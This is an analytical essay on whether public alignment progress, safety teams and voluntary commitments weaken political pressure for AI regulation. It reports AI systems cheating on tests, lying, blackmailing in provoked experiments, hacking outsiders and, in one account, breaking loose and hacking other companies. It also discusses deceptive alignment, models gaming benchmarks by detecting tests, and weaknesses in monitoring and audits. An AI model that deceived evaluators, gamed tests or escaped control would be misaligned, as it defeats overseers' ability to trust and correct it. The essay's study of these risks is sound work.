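# Whether visible alignment progress weakens political pressure for AI restraint

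## The claim and the steps it depends on

Some people who think advanced artificial intelligence could kill or disempower humanity argue that published safety techniques, company safety teams and corporate promises reassure politicians and the public, who then press less hard for laws. On this view, laws that might have slowed or stopped the most dangerous development come late, are weak or never pass. A researcher could therefore make today's systems safer and still leave the world worse off, because the political response to later, more powerful systems would be weaker.

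### What alignment research and safety teams do

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment as the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intends. Alignment research is the technical work towards that goal. Alignment became a practical problem with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next word in text from the internet, so it did not follow instructions. Someone who wanted the French for "apple" had to type a short list of fruits with their French names and leave the one for "apple" blank. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, AI safety researcher David Krueger describes how alignment techniques turned such models into products that people could use without such tricks. The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's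 answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they rated highly. RLHF can make a model better at summarising documents and also more likely to refuse to help with a weapon.

Other alignment research looks for problems without trying to correct the model's behaviour. Interpretability researchers study a network's internal workings to find out what it has learned, which might expose deception. Evaluators test whether a model can do dangerous things, or tends to do them. Some researchers deliberately build models with a known fault to study how the fault arises. This research can produce alarming results as easily as reassuring ones, so its political effect is harder to predict.

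A company's safety team does some of this research and also makes products fit for release. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists seven such teams at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. One works on interpretability, another handles dangerous-capability tests and the company's risk framework, and a third, called Mitigations, trains models to refuse harmful requests and bans abusive accounts.

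Visible alignment progress means any public sign that somebody is handling the risks of AI. A worried politician gets something different from each kind of sign. A new technique or a better test score is strong or weak evidence about how systems behave. A safety team is evidence that the company employs experts who take the danger seriously. A voluntary commitment is a safety promise by a company that no law enforces, such as a promise to test models before release. It can substitute directly for a law because its terms often resemble what a law would require.

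Evidence about how people react to a technique, a safety team or a commitment does not apply to the other two. A legislator could ignore an interpretability paper but still shelve a bill after ten companies signed a pledge. The closest evidence on reactions to techniques comes from research on technical fixes for other problems, such as climate change. Studies of trust and credibility are relevant to safety teams, and the record of industries that regulated themselves is relevant to commitments.

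### The forms restraint can take

Restraint means government limits on developing or releasing advanced AI, and proposals range from mild to drastic. Transparency rules require companies to disclose what they are doing about risk. These rules don't block development or release on their own, but they give officials and the public information to act on. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, may count as a transparency rule. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an account of a campaigners' conference in Washington, reports that some people considered the bill solid transparency regulation and others thought its purpose was to send a message.

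Binding standards go further and tell companies what they must do. New York's proposed RAISE Act would have required frontier AI companies to have safety plans and third-party audits, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* by FAR.AI (2025), a safety research nonprofit. Under licensing, a company needs a regulator's permission before it trains or releases a powerful model. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, favours a similar system, in which developers would have to present a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight and could not legally proceed until a neutral third party had certified it.

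A pause halts some kinds of development for a set time or until developers meet a condition. Moore and Gottlieb's teaching slides *Alignment* quote the most famous call for one, an open letter from March 2023 that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A ban has no scheduled end. Aaron Scher's *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) proposes a treaty that would prohibit large-scale training and restrict research, with an international body to monitor compliance. The campaign group PauseAI US asks members of Congress to support a treaty halting frontier development. According to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Krueger has suggested that the most robust method would be to stop making advanced AI chips.

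Some of these depend on safety research more than others. A licensing authority needs good tests to decide anything, so it relies partly on alignment research, whereas an indefinite ban can operate without such tests. Carlsmith thinks that a regime with no route to approval is less likely to be adopted, while conceding that "shut it all down" has the advantage of simplicity. The same research result might therefore weaken the case for a ban and strengthen the case for licensing.

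### The argument in five steps

Political pressure here means voters, campaigners, experts and legislators demanding restraint, not the laws that result. The reassurance effect is any fall in that pressure that visible alignment progress causes.

1. Safety work produces public signs of progress.
2. Politicians or the public read those signs as showing that the risk is lower.
3. They then demand less restraint.
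4. Governments therefore do less than they would have done.
5. The restraint lost was worth more than the safety gained.

Steps 1 to 4 are about politics, and they could all be true even if alignment research were still well worth doing. Only step 5 implies that the work is harmful overall. Suppose that a body of safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe by *S*, that a certain law would cut it by *R*, and that reassurance lowers the probability of the law passing by *q*. Ignoring any ways the law and the research help each other, the work does net harm only if *q* × *R* is larger than *S*. As an invented example, suppose the law would cut the risk by 10 percentage points and reassurance makes the law 5 points less likely to pass. The expected loss is half a percentage point, so the work does net harm only if it cuts the risk by less than that.

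*R* may also be smaller than campaigners suppose, or negative. Carlsmith, who supports restraint, says it could backfire in several ways, such as by concentrating control of AI in one government or project, or by letting authoritarian states catch up. Delay also prolongs humanity's exposure to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that safe advanced AI might have reduced. Someone who gives these risks enough weight could accept steps 1 to 4 and welcome what they describe.

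Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence in an experiment, so it has to be judged from evidence about single steps. Hardly anyone disputes step 1. On step 2, some experts have clearly taken the signs as good news. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a safety job, believing that current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, went from estimating a 40–50% chance that AI causes human extinction to estimating 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Both are specialists reading technical evidence, so neither case shows that ministers or voters have reacted the same way.

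Krueger suggests how the message might reach people who cannot read that evidence. Krueger argues that when a company calls a model "aligned", it means that the model seems aligned to the company's own researchers, who have no convincing proof. A listener who takes the word as a guarantee will be more reassured than they should be. However, many opponents of restraint doubt that AI will ever be powerful enough to threaten anyone. News that a chatbot behaves better does not affect their reason for opposing a law, and they never added to the pressure for one.

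Step 3 can fail even where step 2 holds, because people want limits on AI for reasons unrelated to alignment. An organizer at the PauseAI US conference said that passers-by at her or his petition stall asked whether it was for or against AI, and many signed at once when told it was against. This is a campaigner's anecdote about people who stopped at a stall, but such hostility would probably persist despite any number of good test results.

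Step 4 depends on the state of a particular legislature. A small dip in public concern could sink a bill that needs one more vote, but it makes no difference to a bill that had no chance of passing. The effect could also go the other way. Carlsmith notes that technical work can help make the case for restraint. If it does, *q* is negative and the work has a political benefit as well as a technical one.

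### Neighbouring claims

People who worry that alignment research backfires are often worried about a different mechanism, that it speeds up AI itself. Michael Nielsen (2025) makes this case in *ASI existential risk*, with RLHF as the main example. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, but RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the media to welcome it. Its success helped to set off a heavily funded race to build stronger systems. This mechanism works through customers and investors, and doesn't require legislators to know about alignment.

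Visible alignment progress may also increase political pressure for restraint. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the open letter calling for a pause followed four months later. A well-behaved product had made the power of AI hard to ignore. Evidence that alignment techniques helped sell chatbots therefore doesn't show that they calmed politicians. The essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment* rejects the conclusion that worried researchers should respond to the acceleration of AI by holding back their work, and calls nearly all such individual withdrawal highly counterproductive.

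Another claim is that alignment progress can lead developers to release systems too early. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to gain from releasing it but still too risky for society as a whole. Extra alignment can move a system into this valley. Even if everyone involved judges the risk correctly, the developer releases the system because it collects much of the profit and bears only part of the danger.

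Wei Dai (2025) makes a related argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Some safety problems are legible, meaning that company leaders and policymakers can understand them and are unlikely to allow deployment while the problems remain unsolved. Others are obscure enough for leaders to miss. Solving the legible problems allows earlier deployment, which leaves less time to solve the obscure ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have low or even negative value, and that making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

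When the person who relents is a policymaker, Dai's argument closely resembles steps 2 to 4, and the main objection to it also applies to those steps. Several readers doubted that unsolved problems make leaders hold anything back. One recalled that about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident, in which xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If a government already overlooks obvious failures, fixing them will do little to weaken its restraint. Still, a defence purchase is weak evidence about how Congress would treat a safety bill, and political attention to AI can change quickly.

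In another version of the argument, the harm comes from uneven adoption. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) starts from a world without regulation. Cautious companies adopt new safeguards and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them and take the lead. The lack of regulation is a premise of this version, whereas in the reassurance argument it is partly a result of the safety work.

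### Why pessimists about alignment care most

Someone who expects current techniques to fail on stronger systems will weigh step 5 very differently. Krueger gives two reasons to expect this failure. A more capable system may learn to pretend to be aligned during training and testing. Companies also plan to have AI build its own successors, which could work so differently from today's models that they need different alignment methods. If current techniques do fail, *S* is close to zero for the systems that matter, and almost any loss of useful restraint outweighs it.

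The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, has reached roughly this position. Its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* calls it "very unlikely" that alignment research will advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI's *Summary: AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2026) considers four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and finds that all but one carry an unacceptable level of risk. In the exception, humanity builds an "off switch", the means to monitor and restrict AI development, and then probably uses it for a long halt.

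The argument requires both pessimism about the research and a belief that restraint is attainable. If governments were never going to act, visible progress could not make them less likely to act. According to the 2024 update, better discussion of extinction risk among policymakers had made meaningful regulation look more likely, and in 2023 MIRI took up the goal of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Once such an agreement seemed possible, anything that might lower its chances had a serious drawback.

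Others think MIRI gave up on the research too early. One reader of the update replied that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the central problem, too few to show that it is hopeless. Carlsmith accepts that some restraint will probably be necessary if alignment proves hard, but rejects abandoning technical work because it could make a difference in many scenarios, with or without substantial restraint.

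Not all campaigners for a halt reject the research either. PauseAI US told volunteers at its conference that it "cautiously" supports some technical safety work, and one critic of the group called this stance insane for its lack of enthusiasm. The author who reported this thought the group had two worries, neither of which depends on the research reassuring politicians: that some of the work advances capabilities while being called safety research, and that researchers who rely on AI companies for computing power and access to models are vulnerable to capture by the industry.

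## When reassurance is false and when it is justified

A politician who stops pressing for restraint may be making a sensible choice if AI has become much safer, but the choice is dangerous if AI only looks safer. Guest and colleagues call this the "false sense of security problem". They worry that alignment work could lead the company executives and regulators who decide on releases, as well as society in general, to believe wrongly that the risk of large-scale accidents or misuse is low. An executive with this belief might release an unsafe product, while a legislator might let a bill to restrain AI fail. The same misleading evidence could cause both mistakes, but only the legislator's reduces political pressure.

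### Three routes to a false sense of security

Alignment work can make a system look more aligned than it is. Guest and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the people judging it into thinking it had succeeded. A language model could do something similar on purpose. In "deceptive alignment", a model with goals of its own behaves well in training so that its developer will deploy it, then pursues those goals afterwards. Guest and colleagues called this hypothetical in 2023 because no existing system seemed capable of it. By 2026, according to Transformer, experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour had produced blackmail, deception and cheating.

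People can make the same mistake about misuse. A company may believe its safeguards are sufficient until users find a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets around them. The safeguards may also cover only part of the danger. Guest and colleagues imagine a model that no longer gives advice on using viruses as weapons but still gives it for other pathogens. Someone who hears only about the improvement could think the whole problem is solved.

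Methods that work on present systems but not on later ones can also create a false sense of security, because people who correctly see that today's risk is low may assume it will stay low. Guest and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing search chatbot, which threatened and insulted users in early 2023 under the name Sydney. They think Microsoft could have used RLHF to make Sydney less blatantly misaligned, and that its failure to do so may have been good for the world. RLHF would not necessarily work on more capable systems, so a well-behaved Sydney might have made people too confident about later ones. Instead, many more people heard about alignment, and the chatbot did little harm.

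The example is plausible, but nobody can know how the public would have reacted if Sydney had been polite. ChatGPT was already popular and well behaved, and that did not prevent the open letter of March 2023. The Pentagon's contract with xAI soon after the "MechaHitler" episode suggests that conspicuous failures don't reliably lead to restraint either. At most, Sydney shows that a visible failure that does little harm can reveal something a quick fix would have hidden.

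Companies can also mislead people through safety-washing, which means doing safety work mainly for appearances. Guest and colleagues suggest that it could improve a company's reputation or help it avoid regulation and boycotts. Outsiders have difficulty identifying it because many techniques make a product both safer and more useful, so a company can present ordinary product development as safety research. Work that only appears to help may also be cheaper than effective safety work.

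A dispute over a letter to Congress shows how hard it is to judge the motives behind reassurance. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for the letter, which concerned incidents in which its model Claude hacked outsiders. The letter attributed the incidents to a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and Anthropic later walked it back. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, accepted that it could have handled the matter better. The letter would have given legislators a reason to worry less, whether Anthropic was trying to protect its image or had misjudged the incidents.

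### The dangerous valley

The dangerous valley, where a developer gains from releasing a system that is still too risky for society, lies between two safe extremes. A developer won't release a system that is very likely to cause a catastrophe, because the developer would suffer too, and releasing a very safe system benefits everyone.

Some invented figures show how wide the valley can be. Suppose that releasing a system is worth $5 billion to society, including $2 billion in profit for the developer. A catastrophe would cost society $1,000 billion, of which the developer would bear $50 billion. The developer gains from release if the chance of catastrophe is below 4%, but society gains only below 0.5%. At a risk of 10%, the developer does not release the system. If alignment work cuts the risk to 2%, the developer releases it, and society gets a benefit of $5 billion but an expected loss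 of $20 billion from catastrophe.

Better information about the system would not change the developer's decision in this example. Guest and colleagues therefore propose changing incentives and powers, such as through licensing. They also suggest limiting how many companies can make such a decision alone, for instance by protecting trained models from theft. However, regulators and the public can enter the valley too. If they accept more danger once a safeguard is in place, they may relax too soon even if they know exactly how dangerous the system is.

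### When lost restraint outweighs the safety gained

Suppose, in another invented example, that AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, that restraint would halve whatever risk there is, and that the public demands and gets restraint whenever it believes the risk is above 10%.

| Case | Risk before any restraint | Risk the public perceives | Restraint? | Final risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety work | 20% | 20% | Yes | 10% |
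| Modest progress, exaggerated | 15% | 8% | No | 15% |
| Modest progress, seen accurately | 15% | 15% | Yes | 7.5% |
| Great progress, seen accurately | 4% | 4% | No | 4% |

The same modest progress either raises the final risk from 10% to 15% or lowers it to 7.5%, depending on what the public believes. If the public wrongly thinks the risk has fallen to 8%, the safety work leaves the world better off only if it cuts the true risk to below 10%, which means it has to reduce the risk by itself more than restraint would have. Great progress easily does this by cutting the risk to 4%. Restraint could still have lowered that to 2%, but the world is much safer than it would have been without the work.

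Safety work can leave the final risk higher even when the public understands that work accurately. Suppose the risk starts at 14%, and the public demands restraint that lowers it to 7%. If safety work first cuts the risk to 9%, and everybody understands this perfectly, the risk falls below the level at which the public demands restraint, so it stays at 9%. Whether this is a mistake depends on how much the public would have to give up for restraint. A public that knowingly accepts a 9% risk to avoid a large sacrifice has not been misled, although people who think 9% is intolerable will still regret the outcome.

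Real politics has no such threshold, and public demand does not automatically lead to laws. The example assumes steps 3 and 4 of the argument to show what would follow from them, so it gives no evidence about how likely they are.

### Leike's evidence from automated auditing

A January 2026 post by Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is a good test of the difference between false and justified reassurance. It is titled *Alignment is not solved*, with a subtitle adding that the problem increasingly looks solvable. Leike had been nervous in 2025 because AI companies were making much heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success, and some of the resulting models cheated on programming tests or lied often. Leike wrote an internal memo about this, but by the end of the year it looked too gloomy.

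Leike changed his mind mostly because of automated auditing, which uses three language models. Researchers give the first model, the auditor, a scenario to investigate, and it tries to get the model under test to misbehave. The scenario might involve, for example, a shopping assistant on the dark web or a shutdown that the tested model can prevent only by harming people. A third model reads the transcript and scores it. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best overall measure of alignment available.

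On this measure, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much more aligned than the two models the company had released in May. Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. Anthropic also created training data to stop models from doing harm while working as agents. Leike reports that such misbehaviour fell to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

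A low score means that one model failed to provoke bad behaviour that another model could recognise. The auditor may not try the right provocation, or the model under test may behave well because it detects the test. Anthropic had some evidence against the second explanation. Its researchers removed training data that was making Opus 4.5 more likely to treat situations as tests. If that tendency had produced the good scores, the model should have behaved worse once the tendency weakened, but it ended up behaving better. Leike concludes that awareness of testing has some effect but explains little of the improvement, and he declines to vouch for other companies' models.

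Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, is less confident about such measures. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she says it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. She also thinks there is no settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Leike's evidence makes a real improvement in 2025 likely, but it falls well short of showing that a later model with a good score is safe.

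Leike writes that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models are not yet superhuman and people can read and understand what they produce. Once people can no longer do so on many tasks, improving a model will be like raising its score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. Leike calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it is unsolved. Anthropic also made little progress in 2025 on difficult tasks with no clear right answer, even though much of its research on overseeing AI focused on them.

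Leike proposes to get around the problem by building an AI that is about as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to work on aligning its successors. People could still check its work. A reader replied that science corrects itself because different people make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model, or of a few similar models, would tend to make the same ones. Their small errors of judgement would also be spread through all their code and analysis, so human checkers could not isolate them. If this objection is right, success with present models is weak evidence that the plan will work.

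The post does not look much like safety-washing. Anthropic benefits if people think its models are safe, but a company concerned only with appearances probably wouldn't have its head of alignment announce that the central problem is unsolved. But readers can repeat the good news and leave out the caveat, and the policy analyst Will Rinehart has used the post to argue against AI laws. A careful author can therefore contribute to a false sense of security without misleading anyone who reads the whole text.

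Later events made the good news look less durable. Leike had written that there was solid evidence that developers could manage misalignment while expanding reinforcement learning. Cotra reports that by September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed that kind of training to improve safety, after a series of misalignment incidents. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. These writers are among the best-known pessimists about AI, and the incidents involved later models than the ones Leike described. The incidents suggest that scores like those from 2025 can stop being a good guide within months, though they don't refute the 2025 scores themselves.

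### Researchers who lowered their estimates

The researchers who told Transformer they had become more optimistic had reasons beyond audit scores. Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that models trained on huge amounts of human writing come to understand human values fairly well, which researchers in 2019 doubted was possible. Garriga-Alonso also expects progress to stay smooth, so that no single new model gives its owner or itself a decisive advantage. Developers could then fail many times and learn from each failure. David Dalrymple was encouraged that current models were more aligned than expected, and thinks weaker, trusted models could help people supervise stronger ones.

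Other people can examine these reasons, so the sharp fall in Dalrymple's estimate of extinction risk does not obviously reflect a false sense of security. But the lower estimate depends on conditions that could change. Cotra wrote in September 2026 that AI progress, already very fast, appeared to be accelerating. If ability jumps sharply from one model to the next, developers will have fewer chances to learn from small failures.

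A lower estimate of the risk also doesn't settle whether restraint is necessary. *Transformer* points out that a one-in-20 chance of extinction could still make AI the greatest threat humanity faces. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science, thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to meet the standards for dangers such as nuclear reactors. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, says basic methods of supervising stronger models have worked better than expected. Greenblatt still thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and that getting it down to 7% would take international coordination and large investments in safety.

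For these two experts, good technical news is compatible with demanding restraint and may even strengthen the case for it, because giving developers more time is more useful if the problem is solvable. Their views are evidence against assuming that step 3 follows from step 2, though neither expert is typical of voters or legislators.

### METR's review of Anthropic's low-risk claim

Anthropic formally assesses the risk from its own models in published reports. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers.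 Risk depends on what a model can do as well as on how it tends to behave, so a rating can worsen while alignment scores improve.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines several arguments for the "low" rating, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm without getting caught), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the resulting harm. The report also lists limitations, including that Anthropic's models might recognise tests more often than it thinks and that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly in larger models.

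METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed this case in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk from models as of July was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

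So the risk was probably low in July 2026, but the claim that alignment work had made it low was poorly supported. The distinction matters because limited capability keeps models safe only temporarily. In November, METR again accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. A legislator who saw only the word "low" in both reviews could easily miss how soon that assessment might stop being true.

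### Whether audits and plain statements can prevent the problem

Guest and colleagues think better information can prevent much false reassurance. They want outside auditors to assess high-risk systems, using evidence likely to reveal even deliberate deception. Researchers should state whether a technique will still work on more capable models, as Leike did. Governments could commission independent experts to check companies' claims about safety research and publish the results. Because mistakes will still happen, developers should keep the ability to withdraw or restrict a model after release, for instance by running it on their own computers instead of letting others download it.

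Outside audits have already exposed weak arguments. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, and said the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. Readers who had only the company's account would have had less reason to doubt the claim.

But the auditors depend on the company for access. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. About two weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

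Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. These ties make METR a weaker check than a regulator with legal powers, but they don't show that its findings are wrong, and its criticisms of Anthropic are evidence that it doesn't simply approve what it sees. Cotra raises the more basic problem that companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute.

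An audit is also a visible sign that somebody is handling the risk. If politicians treat the auditor's presence as proof of safety, the audit could add to the false sense of security it was meant to correct. That is less likely if auditors publish their doubts as prominently as their verdicts and can show the evidence for both.

Guest and colleagues still call alignment work extremely valuable, and they expect that governments and charitable funders can reduce the problems enough for their support to be highly beneficial. Writing in 2023, they did not estimate how often false reassurance occurs or how much it reduces restraint. Their optimism depends partly on institutions adopting the remedies they propose. The most demanding of these, such as licensing, are themselves forms of restraint, so a false sense of security could delay them.

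## Whether safety teams lend AI companies credibility

Few politicians can judge an alignment technique, but all of them can understand that an AI company employs people who worry about catastrophe. Some critics think these employees reassure outsiders while doing little to make the company's systems safer. If so, researchers may help create the belief in step 2, that the risk is lower, simply by working at the company.

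### Perceived and actual safety

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a short post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, Remmelt (2024) gave four reasons for safety researchers not to work at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Remmelt argued that engineers are making AI systems more complex faster than anyone can invent general methods to contain them, and that safety research helps companies build products and gives other researchers ideas for more powerful systems. Remmelt also argued that competition pushes staff into commercial work they didn't join to do, and that looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers.

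The last reason is a charge of safety-washing. A sceptical reader accepted that safety-washing could in principle make the work harmful overall. But the charge also seemed to imply that AI companies should spend less on safety, and the reader wanted much stronger arguments before believing that.

Remmelt replied that an AI company can't operate without the goodwill of staff, investors, customers and regulators. These people mostly judge its systems by what they hear from others, and they will restrict the company only if they think the systems are unsafe. In Remmelt's view, having a safety team leads them to think the systems are safe. Remmelt also believes that nobody can make general-purpose AI safe while companies expand it at close to the current rate, so the team can do little besides change perceptions.

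The sceptic restated the central premise: more or better work by a safety team raises the company's perceived safety much more than its actual safety. Remmelt called this a great summary. The conclusion also requires that the lost restraint was worth more than the safety gained, though the sceptic thought it followed from the premise alone. A team could greatly improve a company's image and still do no political damage if no law was in prospect. Remmelt avoids this comparison by treating the team's contribution to actual safety as practically zero.

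Companies do depend on outsiders, although Remmelt's example is a poor one. Remmelt thinks DeepMind let Google buy it because it could not cover losses like its $649 million loss in 2019 alone, but Google had bought it five years before that loss. The four groups also matter in different ways. A company that impresses recruits and investors can build AI faster, a commercial effect like the one Nielsen described for RLHF. The reassurance effect occurs only if the safety team impresses regulators, legislators or the voters they answer to.

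The sceptic doubted the premise, partly because imperfect techniques might work for long enough to let AI systems do the crucial safety research, much as Leike hopes. Remmelt answered that people who say this have not studied the fundamental limits on controlling any system. The sceptic also pointed out that a team tracking dangerous capabilities could alarm outsiders if it did its job well. Remmelt thought such a team would be excellent marketing, because it implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

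Another objection is that investors and regulators probably can't tell a strong safety team from a mediocre one, so better work may hardly change how safe the company looks. Remmelt called this a fair argument and promised to think about it. If it is correct, a talented but unknown researcher who joins a company adds almost nothing to its image but may still make its models somewhat safer. The credibility argument then applies mainly to the company's decision to have a safety team at all, and to the few researchers famous enough to impress people.

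Outside organisations can lend credibility too. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, lists jobs at AI companies. Its representative defended the listings by arguing that a job at a leading AI company, even outside safety, can be the best career step for some readers. One reader then asked whether the listings produce a halo effect, in which the charity's good reputation improves that of the companies. The defence of the jobs doesn't settle that question, and nobody in the discussion offered evidence of how the listings affect opinions of the companies.

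### Whether companies need a reputation for safety

Companies may not need to look safe to keep racing. In another online discussion, a supporter of AI safety start-ups argued that companies justify the race with money, national security or a vague preference for building things, and that alignment research has little to do with it. The supporter thought campaigners might find it slightly harder to win public support for a pause if AI stopped making obvious mistakes, but doubted that this would change the course of the technology much.

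Anthropic's recent behaviour partly supports this. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if it could not make its models safe. Its reason, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), was that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. Anthropic was appealing to competition, and did not need any research result to make that argument.

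However, the appeal only makes sense if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, MIRI president Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) describes this as the usual excuse of AI company leaders, who say they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. A company that argues this way needs some sign that it is safer than its rivals, and its safety team is an obvious one. Companies that talk only about profits or staying ahead of China don't need such a sign, so the credibility argument is more convincing for Anthropic than for most of its competitors.

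### Whether caution costs a company its lead

The argument about uneven adoption is that reckless companies will ignore new safeguards and take the lead, which assumes that safety is a commercial burden. The first of its four premises is that companies with more capable AI improve it faster, because they attract more investment and their models help to design better ones. This is plausible, but the author admits that the leading companies currently have similar capabilities despite large differences in safety, and simply doesn't expect that to last.

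The second premise, which the author calls perhaps the weakest, is that cautious companies progress more slowly than reckless ones. Safety tests use computing power, and a model that fails them may need retraining. Cautious companies may also turn down profitable contracts. After Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, the US government designated the company a supply-chain risk, which the author says stopped federal contractors from using its products.

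Yet investors do not seem to have held caution against Anthropic. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November. This fits badly with the second premise but rather well with Remmelt's view that a reputation for safety is good for business. The two arguments are in tension, because the more a safety reputation helps a company raise money and hire people, the less reason there is to expect caution to make it lose the lead. Both could hold for a company that kept the reputation but gave up the most expensive precautions, which is roughly what Anthropic's critics now accuse it of doing.

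Few people would dispute the third premise, that a reckless company is more likely than a cautious one to kill everybody. The fourth is that, without a strong advocacy movement, only cautious companies will adopt the safeguards that researchers recommend. The argument includes two other outcomes for comparison. If there is little new research, cautious companies keep running their own modest tests and remain competitive. If researchers and policymakers work together, regulators impose the new standards on every company, fine those that evade them and slow the whole industry down.

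So the author wants more money for lobbying and policy work, ideally without cutting research budgets. The four premises, if accepted, are a good reason to fund advocates but no reason to think that safety researchers make politicians complacent. The argument is relevant to step 5, because it suggests that research is worth less without restraint, but it doesn't test steps 2 and 3.

### What happens if the worried researchers leave

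One reader of *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* replied that resigning from a safety team would make the company's safety-washing only slightly less effective, because somebody less skilled and less worried would take the job. The company would also lose an employee who kept telling colleagues that AI could kill everyone, and the reader thought people in an organisation tend to converge on the beliefs they hear argued persuasively. The reader would even encourage worried people to take jobs building more powerful AI, partly because managers find a warning from an ordinary engineer harder to dismiss than one from the safety department.

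Remmelt thinks this is the wrong way to look at the decision, because protests work better when many people join. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending the jobs and explained why, a community might conclude that it should restrict the companies. Remmelt would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" take the jobs. But if outsiders can't tell good safety teams from bad ones, they won't notice that the new recruits are less talented.

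A critic of the companies argued that if every alignment researcher quit and publicly blamed the AI race, policymakers would be much more likely to ask what was going on. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that the companies could still keep up the appearance of safety. Much ordinary product development now consists of getting models to do what people want when that is hard to specify, such as stopping them from flattering users or cheating on tasks. Most of the people who do this work think little about catastrophe and would not resign, and companies could easily present the work to policymakers as alignment.

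The DeepMind researcher agreed that a public mass resignation could have some effect, but was unsure how much, especially in the political climate of the time. The objection that people who leave will be replaced therefore applies mainly to quiet departures. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and hiring someone to fill his post can't withdraw that warning.

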